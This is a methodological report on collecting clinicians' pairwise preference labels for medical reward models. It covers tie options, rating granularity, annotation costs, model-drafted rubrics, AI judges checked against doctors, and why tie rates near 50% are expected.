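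### Looking up guidelines and recording reasons

Clinicians should be free to look things up, since a correctness label is meant to reflect current medicine rather than one person's memory. The CLEVER raters could use current literature and guidelines. The oncology study added a common cut-off date, June 2024, so that a newly approved drug wouldn't lead raters to judge answers by different standards. Raters also need enough time to look things up. Feng and colleagues' physicians took a median of 127 seconds to compare two answers on five criteria, which leaves little time to read a guideline. Clinicians should also avoid consulting a chatbot, because it may repeat one of the answers being compared.

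A short written reason, citing any guideline the clinician used, lets someone else check the label later. When reasons are optional, most clinicians skip them, as on MedArena. Xu and colleagues instead gave the Quark annotators a menu of dozens of labels for judging helpfulness. One label, "medical risk", covers a missing warning about a drug or about when to see a doctor. Others cover contradictions, repetition and a missing closing summary. Annotators also marked whether a problem affected the whole document, a paragraph or a sentence.

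Menu labels are easy to count, and a developer can use them to find every pair in which an answer lost because it omitted a warning. But a menu can't capture a reason nobody anticipated, and one with many entries about presentation may draw annotators' attention to presentation. For judging correctness, a short menu with a free-text box is a reasonable compromise. The entries could be "false statement", "dangerous omission", "wrong for this patient" and "outdated".

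### What each set of answer options loses

| Options on the form | What the label adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A winner for every pair | Whether the clinician saw any real difference |
| A, B or tie | Pairs with no meaningful difference | Whether tied answers are both good or both bad |
| A, B, both good or both bad | The quality of tied answers | Whether a winning answer is acceptable, and which of two bad answers is worse |
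| A or B, much or slightly better | The apparent size of the difference | The reason for the difference |

Forced choice distorts the data most when ties are common. Suppose three clinicians each see no difference between two answers and choose at random. They will all pick the same answer a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise. The dataset will then contain some unanimous preferences and many disagreements, although the clinicians held the same opinion. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes this shared indifference from real disagreement, but under forced choice the two look the same in the data. In practice the labels are likely to be worse than random, because a clinician with no medical reason to choose may go by length or layout.

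This problem is common in general-purpose datasets. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that annotation guidelines usually rule out ties, which pushes the data towards the Bradley–Terry model's assumption that every comparison has a winner. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), some pairs differed only in punctuation, but the researchers still asked annotators to mark one answer as slightly better. Around 18% of all labels fell into the "slightly better" categories, and the researchers trained on them as ordinary wins.

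A developer can offer both a tie and a "slightly better" option and still keep most of the information that forced choice would collect from hesitant clinicians, who may be right more often than not. Forced choice does, however, prevent clinicians from choosing a tie to avoid a tiring decision.

A tie option needs a definition, because clinicians differ in how large a difference they need to see before they pick a winner. Hosseini and colleagues' data show how much this matters. Two doctors per batch, from radiology and pathology, compared 400 pairs of answers on six criteria. For correctness, they had to choose the answer that better matched what scientists and clinicians currently agree on. The doctors agreed on 36% to 49% of pairs, depending on the batch, compared with 25% to 42% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.07 to 0.27.

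Across all six criteria, the doctors disagreed 1,239 times, but they chose opposite winners in only 138 of these cases (11%). In 819 (66%), one doctor chose a winner and the other called a tie, so much of the disagreement may have been about how large a difference must be to rule out a tie. *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), which is not a medical study, lets experts declare a tie when they find no meaningful difference in quality, but not merely because both texts are acceptable. This rule is usable for correctness, where a "meaningful difference" could be one that might change what the patient does or what happens to them.

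Hosseini and colleagues and Kocaman and colleagues both used two tie options, one for good answers and one for bad. The CLEVER form had "neutral" for answers of similar quality and "none" for cases where no answer met the required standard. Kocaman and colleagues argue that without "none", raters feel pressure to choose the least bad answer. That is a good reason to record that both answers failed, but a clinician who chooses "none" cannot record that one answer was merely unhelpful and the other dangerous.

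Reusing the same options for every question causes further confusion. Hosseini and colleagues offered "tie (equally good)" and "neither (equally bad)" even when asking which answer posed the higher risk of harm. A doctor who thought both answers were safe could reasonably have chosen "tie" because both were good, or "neither" because neither was harmful.

Developers can avoid most of these problems by having the clinician first mark each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and then choose the more correct one or a tie. If both answers are dangerous, the clinician can still choose the more correct one, and the developer will know that it isn't a good answer. Different criteria also need separate comparisons. In *PACE-RAG* (2026), for example, three medical experts compared drug recommendations on six criteria, including accuracy and safety, and chose a winner or a tie on each.

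### Graded strength and the Quark scheme

Graded options let annotators record how much better the winner is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants judged some of the same pairs twice. They favoured the same answer again in 73.9% of cases they had first rated "much better", but in only 58.6% (17 of 29) of those they had first rated "slightly better". With so few repeats, the gap could be due to chance, but a larger audit found a similar pattern. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) set one annotator aside and looked at general-purpose pairs on which the rest agreed about the winner. The stronger their preferences were, the more likely the remaining annotator was to agree with them. The audit doesn't show that the steps between ratings are equal, so a developer has no firm basis for counting "much better" as exactly two or three times "slightly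 better".

The Quark scheme has three levels:

| Level | Differences in substance | Differences in presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One answer is correct and the other has severe errors, or one misses the user's main need | A large gap in structure, formatting or readability |
| Moderate | The weaker answer is partly usable but incomplete, less accurate or potentially misleading | A noticeable gap in organisation or formatting |
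| Slight | None in the core dimensions, such as correctness | Style, punctuation, word choice or length |

Each preference level mixes medical content with presentation. An annotator can record a "significant" difference because one answer invents a drug interaction or is badly laid out. If a developer gives strong preferences more weight in training, both judgements get the same weight. The reason labels could distinguish them, but only if the developer uses those labels in training.

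The "slight" level is meant for answers that are equally correct and meet the user's need equally well. Its last rule reads, "If all dimensions are equal, prefer the more concise response." This rule turns a tie on correctness into a win for the shorter answer.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs. In 500, the answers are tied in substance, and the shorter answer wins half of the rest. If annotators record the ties as ties, the shorter answer wins 250 of the 500 decisive pairs, so length does not help a reward model predict the winner. If they follow the brevity rule and choose the shorter answer in every tie, it wins 750 of the 1,000 pairs, and a reward model could predict three-quarters of the labels from length alone.

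Xu and colleagues want to discourage wordiness, which is defensible because reward models often come to favour longer answers. The rule also appears in an appendix on helpfulness, where brevity has a place, so it may never have applied to the correctness labels. It is unclear how annotators used it. Taken literally, it would allow a tie only between answers of equal length, yet Xu and colleagues report that annotators saw no clear winner in about half of the pairs. A developer who wants shorter answers can add an adjustable length penalty during training, which is much easier to find and remove than a preference for brevity in the correctness labels.

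High agreement wouldn't reveal the problem either, because clinicians may agree more readily on conciseness than on factuality. In CLEVER, conciseness was the most reliable of the three criteria and factuality the least. For factuality in the comparison between the smaller company model and GPT-4o, the intraclass correlation for a single rater (where 1 is perfect agreement) was between −0.10 and 0.14, depending on the formula. When the raters judged the same cases again two weeks later, about 83% of their labels stayed the same. So they seem to have had stable but different views of what was factual.

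### Judging whole answers or single sentences

A clinician who reads a whole answer can overlook one wrong sentence in it. To test whether smaller units help, Bologna and colleagues compared whole-answer and sentence-level ratings of 300 answers to real patient questions. For the sentence-level ratings, the physicians judged up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer. They rated each answer on its own, but the results are also relevant to pairwise comparisons, because a clinician has to assess both answers before choosing one.

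| Criterion | Whole answer | Single sentences | Sentences combined into one yes/no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

The figures are values of Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of options, regardless of how often annotators use each one. Bologna and colleagues conclude that developers should judge correctness sentence by sentence and relevance across the whole answer. The advice on relevance is convincing, because a sentence of background may look irrelevant alone and still help to answer the question.

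The result for correctness is weaker than it looks because the physicians rated nearly all sentences correct, with an average score of about 0.97. If two physicians each marked 97% of sentences as correct and chose the other 3% at random, they would agree on about 94% of sentences, and Randolph's kappa with three options would be 0.91. The published 0.90 is therefore compatible with physicians who never found the same error. It shows that they agreed most sentences were correct, which is less useful to a developer who wants to catch the incorrect ones.

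Sentence-level rating still has a practical advantage, because it produces a list of suspect statements that another clinician can check. Bologna and colleagues found that rating three sentences per answer gave scores close to those from six, in about the time needed to judge the whole answer. Sampling sentences this way works for estimating a model's average quality, but it is risky for labelling a pair. If one sentence out of six contains a dangerous dose, a random sample of three will miss it half the time. Rating sentences separately can also miss errors that arise from their combination, such as two doses that are each correct but unsafe together.

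For preference pairs, annotators can combine the two approaches by highlighting wrong statements before choosing a winner. The highlights give the developer sentence-level evidence from the full text, and annotators can still consider context and omissions in their final choice.

### What a dataset's documentation must state

Many published studies leave out basic facts about their procedure. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* reviewed 142 studies and found that 80 (56%) did not report whether the raters were blind. Even unflattering details help a reader. *Evaluation and Comparison of Large Language Model Responses to Frequently Asked Questions*, a study of knee pain, reports that its four raters were all authors of the paper and had no calibration exercise.

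Agreement figures are especially easy to misread. Feng and colleagues count two ratings as agreeing if they are no more than one step apart on a five-point scale, so "about equal" agrees with both "A is somewhat better" and "B is somewhat better". They report agreement of 74% to 77%, but two physicians who picked options at random would agree 52% of the time. Their figures are therefore not directly comparable with the 36% to 49% for correctness in Hosseini and colleagues' data. The weighted kappa was 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the criteria and 0.09 on the fifth. Estimates of agreement also depend on how many pairs the physicians share. In *MedSonor*, all six physicians judged the same 18 comparisons and divided up the rest, which reduced their work but gives only a rough estimate of agreement.

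To make a tie rate and an agreement figure interpretable, the documentation should state:

- **Questions:** their source and dates, the rules for excluding or rewriting them, and the number in each specialty.
- **Answers:** the models and settings that produced them, whether both answers came from the same model, any length limit, and any editing before clinicians saw them.
- **Clinicians:** their number, specialties, countries and experience, how the developer checked their credentials, and any link to a company whose model they judged.
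- **Assignment and training:** whether questions matched specialties, what the pilot involved, and how many people or judgements the developer excluded and why.
- **Display:** what the developer hid, whether the order was random, and whether clinicians saw citations.
- **Reference material:** whether clinicians could look things up, and which country's guidelines and which cut-off date applied.
- **Instructions:** the exact question and options, the definition of a tie, and any tie-breaking rule such as a preference for the shorter answer.
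- **Raw counts:** how often clinicians used each option, with ties, "both bad" and "can't judge" reported separately, before any filtering or merging.
- **Agreement:** the number of judgements per pair, the number of pairs judged by more than one clinician, the exact formula, and separate results for each criterion before filtering.
- **Final labels:** how the developer combined or adjudicated the judgements, and whether the individual judgements are available.

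## What expert labels cost and which parts of the work models can do

Trial rounds, written reasons, highlighted errors and second opinions all take clinicians' time, and that time makes up most of the cost of a preference pair:

cost per judged pair = hourly pay × (annotators × minutes each + share adjudicated × minutes per adjudication) / 60 + fixed costs / number of pairs

The fixed costs are mainly recruitment and training. A developer who discards ties also has to spread the bill over fewer pairs:

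cost per decisive pair = cost per judged pair / (1 − tie rate)

Suppose two clinicians each spend five minutes on every pair, and a senior clinician spends ten minutes settling each disagreement. If they disagree on 30% of pairs, which is about how often any two physicians disagreed in Lyu and colleagues' study, the average pair takes 13 minutes of clinicians' time. That costs $32.50 if everyone earns $150 an hour. Four paid hours of training for each of 50 clinicians add $30,000, or $1.50 a pair over 20,000 pairs, which brings the total to $34 a pair.

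At a tie rate of 50%, each decisive pair then costs $68. It would cost $42.50 at 20% and $136 at 75%. A developer who also trains on the ties gets more training data for the same money.

### Two published cases

Lyu and colleagues, who work at the Chinese company Ant Group and two universities, started from 103,575 questions in general-purpose preference datasets. They used GPT-5.1 to pick out the 7,034 medical ones and spot-checked the results by hand. The datasets already contained ordinary users' votes, but these matched the physicians' choices only 60% to 64% of the time, so the researchers paid for three new labels on every pair.

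GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric for each question, with 7 to 20 items that a good answer should satisfy. One physician suggested corrections and another checked the result. If they disagreed, the rubric went through another round. About 75% of the rubrics passed in the first round, 15% in the second and 9% in the third.

The 111 physicians worked 632.2 hours at $24 an hour, for a total of $15,172.80. That is 5.4 minutes and $2.16 per pair. The preference labels required 21,102 judgements, and the rubric rounds required about 18,850 more readings because two physicians took part in each round. If the reported hours cover both, each judgement or reading took 57 seconds on average. If they cover only the rubrics, each rubric reading took about two minutes and the total leaves out the cost of the preference labels.

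Either way, the physicians had little time to read. A typical pair of MedArena answers has about 8,200 characters, or perhaps 1,350 words, and takes more than five minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Lyu and colleagues may have used shorter answers, but a physician who spends a minute on a pair is probably skimming, and MedArena's clinicians worked just as quickly.

*ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much slower process. The team, at the Chinese company Xunfei Healthcare, hired ten licensed physicians with at least five years of clinical practice. Physicians assessed each pair independently, and a senior physician settled disagreements. The figures below assume that two physicians assessed each pair and that the published time and pay apply to each of them.

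| | Lyu and colleagues | Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 7,034, for training | 795, for testing |
| Readings per pair | Three labels and at least two rubric readings | Two, plus adjudication of disagreements |
| Physicians' time per pair | 5.4 minutes in total | About 60 minutes in total |
| Pay | $24 an hour | $4 per reading, or about $8 an hour |
| Cost per pair | $2.16 | About $8 before adjudication |

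Much of the difference in time comes from the task. Geng and colleagues' physicians checked both answers against a long rubric that a model had drafted. The model's output averaged about 3,900 tokens per question, or roughly 2,900 words, which would take 12 minutes just to read. The criteria fall into three groups, which are safety, proficiency (mainly accuracy and completeness) and excellence (such as empathy). The answer with fewer safety violations wins. Proficiency breaks ties on safety, and excellence breaks any ties that remain.

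Half an hour therefore produced several verdicts instead of one. After the researchers dropped the criteria that didn't separate the two answers, they had 5,505 comparisons on single criteria, or about seven per pair. Each of these decisive comparisons took less than nine minutes of physicians' time on average. But a reward model learns less from seven verdicts on the same two answers than from seven verdicts on different pairs.

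It also makes sense to spend more on each pair in a test set, because a wrong label there distorts every later evaluation. Geng and colleagues used rubrics and labels from models for their training set of about 50,000 questions, and physicians corrected batches of them. Two half-hour readings for every training question would have taken about 52,000 hours and cost about $416,000, even at $8 an hour.

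The slower physicians agreed more, with a weighted kappa of 0.88 compared with a plain kappa of 0.47 for Lyu and colleagues' preference labels. Their higher agreement doesn't show that the extra time made the labels more accurate, because two physicians who check the same written rubric will usually agree more often than two who judge whole answers by their own standards. If the rubric is wrong, they may agree on the wrong verdict.

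Neither team varied the time clinicians spent while keeping the task the same, but a developer could do so in a pilot. One group of clinicians would judge 200 pairs at normal speed, and another would spend half an hour on each of the same pairs, consulting guidelines. At $150 an hour, two slow readings of all 200 pairs would cost $30,000. If the slow group found dosing errors that the fast group had missed, the developer would have a reason to pay for more time. If the slow group reversed hardly any verdicts, the money would be better spent on more pairs.

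### What physicians earn for this work

American physicians earn far more than either study paid. Mercor's *Medical Expert*, a job listing from a platform that recruits specialists for AI companies, offered $130 to $180 an hour to physicians with at least two years of practice in the US. The developer also pays whatever the platform charges.

Averages across professions are a poor guide to what physicians cost. Fortune (2026) gives Mercor's average rate as $86 an hour, but that average includes people who write financial memos and legal briefs. Rates vary widely between fields. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports up to $400 an hour for a civil rights lawyer, $170 for a physicist and up to $120 for a software engineer.

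Pay in China is closer to the rates in the two studies. Yicai's *训练大模型的医生干不动了* (2026) (roughly, "The doctors who train AI models can't keep going") contains interviews with three people who had left such jobs. One, with a master's degree in neurosurgery, earned 13,000 yuan a month for scoring a health chatbot's replies, compared with about 5,000 at a community clinic. At 7 yuan to the dollar and 174 working hours a month, 13,000 yuan is about $11 an hour.

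The physicians in both studies probably practised in China, given the pay and the companies involved. A developer serving American patients would save a lot of money by hiring there, but the clinicians would work under different guidelines, so their labels could be wrong for those patients on questions like the mammogram one.

The interviews also suggest how targets can make labels worse. One man, who didn't yet hold a physician's licence, tagged diagnoses and treatments in hospital records. His daily target rose from 150 patients to more than 280, and by the end he didn't get the full bonus even for 300. A long history could take him more than 20 minutes. A new patient's record took two or three, so 300 of those would take at least ten hours.

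The chatbot scorers had better safeguards. Two people scored each conversation and argued until they agreed, and a team leader reviewed the result. But they also had an unwritten rule against giving full marks too easily. The leader sent back work with too many perfect scores, so the scorers looked for faults in good answers. Similar pressure on clinicians comparing two answers would lead them to pick a winner when they thought the answers were tied. A developer could accidentally create this pressure by paying only for pairs with a winner, or by questioning clinicians when they choose a tie but not when they pick a winner.

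### A budget for 10,000 decisive pairs

At a tie rate of 50%, a developer who wants 10,000 decisive pairs has to pay for 20,000 judged pairs.

| Work on each pair | Hourly pay | Per judged pair | Per decisive pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues' 5.4 minutes | $24 | $2.16 | $4.31 | $43,000 |
| Two half-hour readings | $8 | $8 | $16 | $160,000 |
| Two half-hour readings | $24 | $24 | $48 | $480,000 |
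| Two five-minute readings, adjudication and training | $150 | $34 | $68 | $680,000 |
| Two half-hour readings | $150 | $150 | $300 | $3 million |

The highest total is about 70 times the lowest because time differs by a factor of 11 and pay by a factor of about 6. The first row combines figures from two projects. Its cost comes from Lyu and colleagues, whose published breakdown contains no ties, and its tie rate is the upper figure that the Quark team reported.

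Developers can also collect fewer expert judgements without using a model. Lyu and colleagues collected three votes on every pair, but when the first two physicians agree, the third can't change the majority. Asking a third physician only when the first two disagreed would have produced the same winners with about 4,900 (23%) fewer judgements. It would not have recorded how often a third physician dissented from the first two, which matters if the labels are to show the strength of support for each answer.

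### Labels from a model, checked on a sample

Models can safely do some of the preparation, such as picking out medical questions, but it is harder to hand over the decision about which answer is more correct. *Hippocrates* (Acikgoz, İnce and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to have a model decide. It used real patients' questions from the website iCliniq, each answered by a doctor, by ChatGPT and by the medical chatbot ChatDoctor. GPT-4 chose the best answer, following instructions adapted from an earlier study's questions for medical professionals. The labelling cost $120 and led to a dataset of 15,258 preference samples, at less than a cent each.

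Two doctors then judged 250 of the samples under the same instructions:

| Judges | Same choice | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and doctor 1 | 68.9% | 0.376 |
| GPT-4 and doctor 2 | 83.6% | 0.672 |
| Doctor 1 and doctor 2 | 70.8% | 0.416 |

Acikgoz and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 falls within the range of human disagreement and could make costly doctors' labels unnecessary. The table supports the first claim better than the second. All three kappas imply a chance agreement of 50%, as expected if the judges chose between two options about equally often. With only two options, the three agreement rates determine how the judges must have split:

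- All three agreed on about 62% of the samples.
- GPT-4 sided with doctor 2 against doctor 1 on 22%.
- GPT-4 sided with doctor 1 against doctor 2 on 7%.
- GPT-4 contradicted both doctors on 9%.

When the two doctors agreed, GPT-4 chose the other answer about 13% of the time. These samples deserve the closest look, because a judgement shared by two doctors is less likely to be one person's slip. If doctors make different mistakes, some of them cancel out over many training pairs, but a single model tends to repeat its mistake on every similar pair. The reward model then learns that mistake.

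*UltraMedical* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 on a much larger scale, to score answers from eight models to each of about 100,000 questions and instructions. This gave 1.8 million pairs with different scores. The whole project cost about $20,000, including writing questions and answers. For a smaller version with one pair per question, the researchers chose the top-scoring answer as the winner and broke ties at the top in favour of GPT-4's own answer. Because GPT-4 might favour its own writing, they used a newer version of it as the judge, but the newer version could have the same bias. The tie-break added to any such bias, because GPT-4's answer won even when another answer had the same score.

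Three experts with research experience in biomedicine checked 1,000 of the pairs. The researchers kept 777, dropping those where the experts couldn't agree or both answers were wrong. The experts' choice differed from GPT-4's on 163 of these (21%). The experts corrected only the test set, so any errors GPT-4 made in the training pairs remain. The error rate there could be higher or lower than 21%, because the researchers sorted the test pairs by difficulty and length and removed many of the doubtful ones.

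Newer models do better, although an average can hide their weaknesses. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge answers against each criterion in a rubric, and 93.2% of its labels were consistent with the experts'. They also tested GPT-5 as a judge, and it matched the physicians on 92% of the proficiency comparisons but only 77% of the safety comparisons. Safety made up 230 of the 5,505 comparisons in the test set, so a judge could get all of them wrong and lose only about 4 percentage points of overall agreement. But under the safety-first rule, a single wrong safety verdict can reverse the result for the whole pair.

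It is also unclear whether GPT-4.1 was too strict or too lenient as a judge. In 64% of its errors, it flagged an acceptable answer as a violation, and in 34% it missed a real one. By Geng and colleagues' own definitions, it was more often too strict, yet they conclude that it was too lenient about safety. A developer would have to settle this before trying to correct for the errors.

A sample of 250 pairs can estimate ordinary disagreement to within a few percentage points, but it can't rule out rare, dangerous errors. If clinicians found no such errors in 250 random pairs, the true rate could still be about 1.2%, or 240 pairs in a dataset of 20,000. Checking extra pairs about drug doses, pregnancy, children and emergencies therefore makes sense. Reading each of the 250 pairs twice, at half an hour per reading, would cost $37,500 at $150 an hour, about 300 times what Acikgoz and colleagues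 paid for GPT-4's labels. The developer has to repeat the check after any change to the judge or its instructions.

### Pairs made by inserting known errors

A developer can also introduce errors into a correct answer, so that the better answer is known in advance. de Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Correctness*, using five medical benchmarks that had reference answers. For exam questions, their program swapped the right option for a wrong one. For clinical calculations, it changed the numbers in the formula. For descriptions of clinical trials, it added or deleted details of the participants, treatments and outcomes measured.

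The program made several damaged versions of each calculation or trial description, scored them against the reference answer and ranked them. It then paired versions that were close together in the ranking to make hard pairs and versions that were far apart to make easy ones.

The team used about 27,000 such pairs to train a small model to judge answers. The model writes out a verdict instead of giving a score, as a conventional reward model does. For the best version, the team trained the model first on verdicts by Claude Opus 4.6 and then on the pairs, with a reward for each correct choice. They used Claude's output only when its verdict or scores agreed with the known winner, so they could filter its labels without asking a clinician.

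The trained judge was right on 81% of the test pairs on average, and the strongest commercial models did better on average. On calculations and trial descriptions, the trained judge was right on 90% of the easiest third of the pairs, 83% of the middle third and 69% of the hardest. Training the model on the pairs without the first stage left it 6 percentage points worse than before training.

These results show that the method can control difficulty, but not that its labels match clinicians' judgements. The test pairs came from the same program as the training pairs, and automatic measures determined the winners. For calculations, the winner was the version numerically closer to the right result. Suppose a drug needs a lower dose when a patient's kidney clearance is below 30 ml per minute, and the true value is 31. An answer of 29 would win over an answer of 36, even though 29 would wrongly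 lower the dose.

Inserted errors also reflect the developer's assumptions about what counts as an error. Changing "every two years" to "every three years" in an answer about mammograms creates a mistake in the United States but not in England, where three years is the standard screening interval. The method also covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to insert, so a reward model may learn to spot an odd number in an otherwise fluent paragraph and still miss a plausible but outdated treatment.

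A clinician can catch many of these problems quickly, because the task is to check one change instead of comparing two full answers. The question could be, "Was the original statement right for this patient, and does the change make the answer worse?" A one-minute check would cost $2.50 at $150 an hour, compared with $68 for a decisive pair in the earlier example. The method also works for omissions. Deleting the warning about BRCA variants from a good answer produces a pair that differs only in that warning, so the clinician just has to decide whether it matters.

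### Synthetic pairs first, expert pairs last

Xu and colleagues trained the Quark reward model first on a large set of cheap synthetic preference pairs, then on more expensive pairs labelled by experts. They had stronger models, such as Gemini 3 Pro, find logical flaws in answers and generate the synthetic pairs. The reasoning is that a model can learn from cheap data that a wrong answer should score lower than a right one, and training on expert labels can then correct its finer judgements.

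Training on the expert data last means that clinicians' judgements can correct what the model learned from synthetic data, but only on the kinds of question that their pairs cover. If the synthetic data contains a wrong rule about children's doses and the expert data has few questions about children, the model will probably keep the rule. Late training on a small dataset can also make a model forget what it learned earlier. Xu and colleagues tried to limit this by training on medical text beforehand and adjusting only a small number of parameters.

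There is little evidence for the method. Xu and colleagues report a 1% to 2% gain in accuracy for their correctness model, but the gain came from using tied pairs, not from the order of training. A developer could test the order by training one reward model on expert pairs alone, another on synthetic pairs alone and a third on both in sequence, then comparing them on held-out expert pairs.

Once synthetic data covers the obvious errors, the experts' time is best spent on close calls, where ties are more common. If the tie rate among their pairs rises from 50% to 75%, each decisive pair costs twice as much. The developer may still save money by needing fewer decisive pairs.

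### Rubrics that a model drafts and physicians edit

A model can also draft the rubric that it or another model will use to grade answers. Lyu and colleagues studied how much physicians' editing adds to such rubrics. They trained copies of a four-billion-parameter model with different rubrics and tested them on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with scoring criteria, and LLMEval-Med, a benchmark based on clinical cases and medical records.

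| Training | HealthBench, hard questions | HealthBench, overall | LLMEval-Med, reasoning | LLMEval-Med, safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| Model's draft rubrics | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Rubrics edited by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Rubrics built from shared principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| Shared principles, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

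The drafts alone produced most of the gain on the hard HealthBench questions. Compared with the drafts alone, editing added 4.1 points to the overall HealthBench score and 6.9 to reasoning, but the safety score was 3.6 points lower. Lyu and colleagues write that physicians' supervision made safety-critical behaviour more consistent, but the safety score doesn't support this. A gap of that size could be variation between training runs, so it isn't good evidence that editing reduced safety.

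The comparison is also weaker evidence about replacing physicians than it seems, because GPT-5.1 was shown which answer the physicians had preferred before it drafted each rubric. Even the unedited drafts therefore depended on the physicians' votes. The table shows what editing adds once a developer has paid for expert preferences, but not how well the drafts would work without those preferences.

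Reusing the physicians' edits may save more than skipping them. Lyu and colleagues grouped recurring rubric items into 119 general principles, which physicians refined. Under one principle, if a question can't be settled without an examination or test, the answer should state this limit and avoid a definite diagnosis. GPT-5.1 classified each new question by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task, and turned the matching principles into a rubric. Physicians didn't have to label the 16,872 additional questions, and scores rose on all four measures. But an error in one principle would affect every question that uses it.

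A model also has to apply the finished rubric, and careful editing can still go to waste if that model misreads one criterion in ten. Lyu and colleagues chose Qwen3-32B for this after it agreed with GPT-4.1 on 87.6% of 11,446 judgements. That figure measures agreement between two models, not how often a physician would accept the score.

Rules drafted by a model have their own typical errors. In one of Geng and colleagues' examples, a relative of an 83-year-old woman with liver cancer asks what to expect, in a message that begins "If you are a doctor". The model drafted a rule that penalised any answer disclosing that it came from an AI, because this broke the requested role. An expert objected, and the revised rule calls for a professional tone but treats the disclosure as a safety feature. "If you are a doctor" looks like a stock phrase, so the original rule could have mislabelled many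 pairs.

Geng and colleagues fed corrected rubrics back to the model as examples, and 96.4% of its drafts eventually passed the experts' review. A pass shows that experts found a draft acceptable, but they might have written different criteria themselves. A reviewer can easily delete a wrong item but may not notice a missing one, especially in a review of two minutes or less. Developers can measure these omissions by having some physicians list the essential points of a good answer before they see the draft, and counting how many of those points the draft left out.

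## Why so many pairs are judged equal

When both answers come from similar models, a tie rate of about 50% or higher can be expected from simple arithmetic. Such a rate in a pilot doesn't necessarily mean that the annotators were careless or the form was badly designed, but a 50% rate does double the cost of each decisive pair. The rate also depends on what clinicians have to judge, and the label "tie" covers several situations that a developer should handle differently.

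### Published tie rates

For Quark, Xu and colleagues report ties of "up to 50%" on correctness and about 50% overall, but they don't say how many pairs these figures cover or how often annotators agreed. "Up to" also suggests that the correctness tie rate was lower in some of the data.

The same report gives counts from a blind test of three versions of the Quark team's model, which differed mainly in how training balanced several reward signals. Senior physicians judged answers to 100 hard cases involving multiple illnesses, rare diseases or ethical dilemmas. A version with adaptive weights won 32 comparisons against a version with equal weights, tied 53 and lost 15. Another version, which combined equal weights with extra instruction tuning, won 36, tied 46 and lost 18. With 100 cases, each tie rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so both are consistent with 50%. However,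 the physicians judged overall quality, so these figures can't confirm the one for correctness.

Three other studies give context for the Quark figures. In *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal et al., 2026), four physicians compared a model for hospital decisions with three others. In *Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models for Multilingual Pathology Report Generation* (Lin, Chang et al., 2026), two pathologists ranked reports that three models wrote from the same dictation. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2025) analysed about 160,000 votes by the general public on Chatbot Arena and its offshoots for search and images.

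| Study | What people judged | Options | Tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, training data | Correctness | A winner or no significant difference | Up to 50% |
| Xu and colleagues, 100 hard cases | Overall quality | Better, same, worse | 53% and 46% |
| Feng and colleagues, Gemini against Claude | Accuracy | Five-point scale with "about equal" in the middle | About 45% |
| Nagar and colleagues | Overall quality | A, tie, B | About 1% |
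| Wu and colleagues | Preference | A, B, tie, neither | Not stated, probably below 25% |
| Lin and colleagues | Accuracy and suitability of reports | Ranking, with ties for clinically similar reports | Shown only in a chart |
| Tang and colleagues | Preference of the general public | A, B, draw | 30% to 40% |

The MedArena figure is a rough estimate from win rates. The ten ranked models won 38% of their comparisons on average. If every vote had produced a winner and all models had appeared equally often, the average would have been 50%, so "tie" and "neither" together may account for about 24% of votes. The true share is probably lower, because the ranking leaves out two of the strongest models.

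Physicians in Nagar and colleagues' study judged only 1% of pairs equal, but they were asked to consider formatting and presentation as well as accuracy. The answers also differed greatly in length. In the main benchmark, the new model's answers averaged about 8,300 characters and GPT-5's about 3,000. Physicians could therefore nearly always find a reason to prefer one answer, even if neither was clearly more correct. When the two orthopaedic surgeons agreed on a winner, it was the longer answer 98.7% of the time.

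The two family doctors in the study agreed on only 47.4% of pairs, about as often as coin tosses would. But when the alternative was GPT-5, they chose opposite winners in 69 of 97 pairs, more often than expected by chance. They seem to have had firm, opposing preferences rather than no preference.

An AI judge produced far more ties on the same kind of case. It checked each answer against pass-or-fail criteria written for that patient and added up the points. The new model and GPT-5 got the same score in 47% to 57% of cases, depending on the type of decision. Many answers that met the same criteria must still have differed in ways that could affect which one a physician preferred.

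Results from the MOOVE platform also fit the pattern that people find more ties when they judge accuracy than when they judge overall quality. Elhassan and colleagues found that clinicians gave both answers the same accuracy score in 37% of comparisons. The platform also lets clinicians call two answers equal overall. *MeditronFO* (2026) took 576 MOOVE pairs on which all reviewers agreed and dropped every pair that either the clinicians or an AI judge had called equal. As many as 495 remained, so the clinicians called at most 81 (14%) equal. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because unanimous pairs probably contain fewer ties than others.

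### If every answer is either right or wrong

Suppose that every answer is simply right or wrong, that clinicians can always tell which, and that each answer has the same independent chance e of being wrong. Two answers tie if both are wrong, which has probability e², or if both are right, which has probability (1 − e)²:

tie rate = e² + (1 − e)²

| Chance that an answer is wrong | Both wrong | Both right | Tie rate |
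|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 30% | 9% | 49% | 58% |
| 10% | 1% | 81% | 82% |

A pair has a winner only if one answer is right and the other is wrong. If each answer has an independent probability e of being wrong, the chance of this is 2e(1 − e). This is highest when e is 0.5, where it reaches 50%, so the expected tie rate is at least 50%. By this calculation, the Quark experts picked a winner in about as many pairs as they could have.

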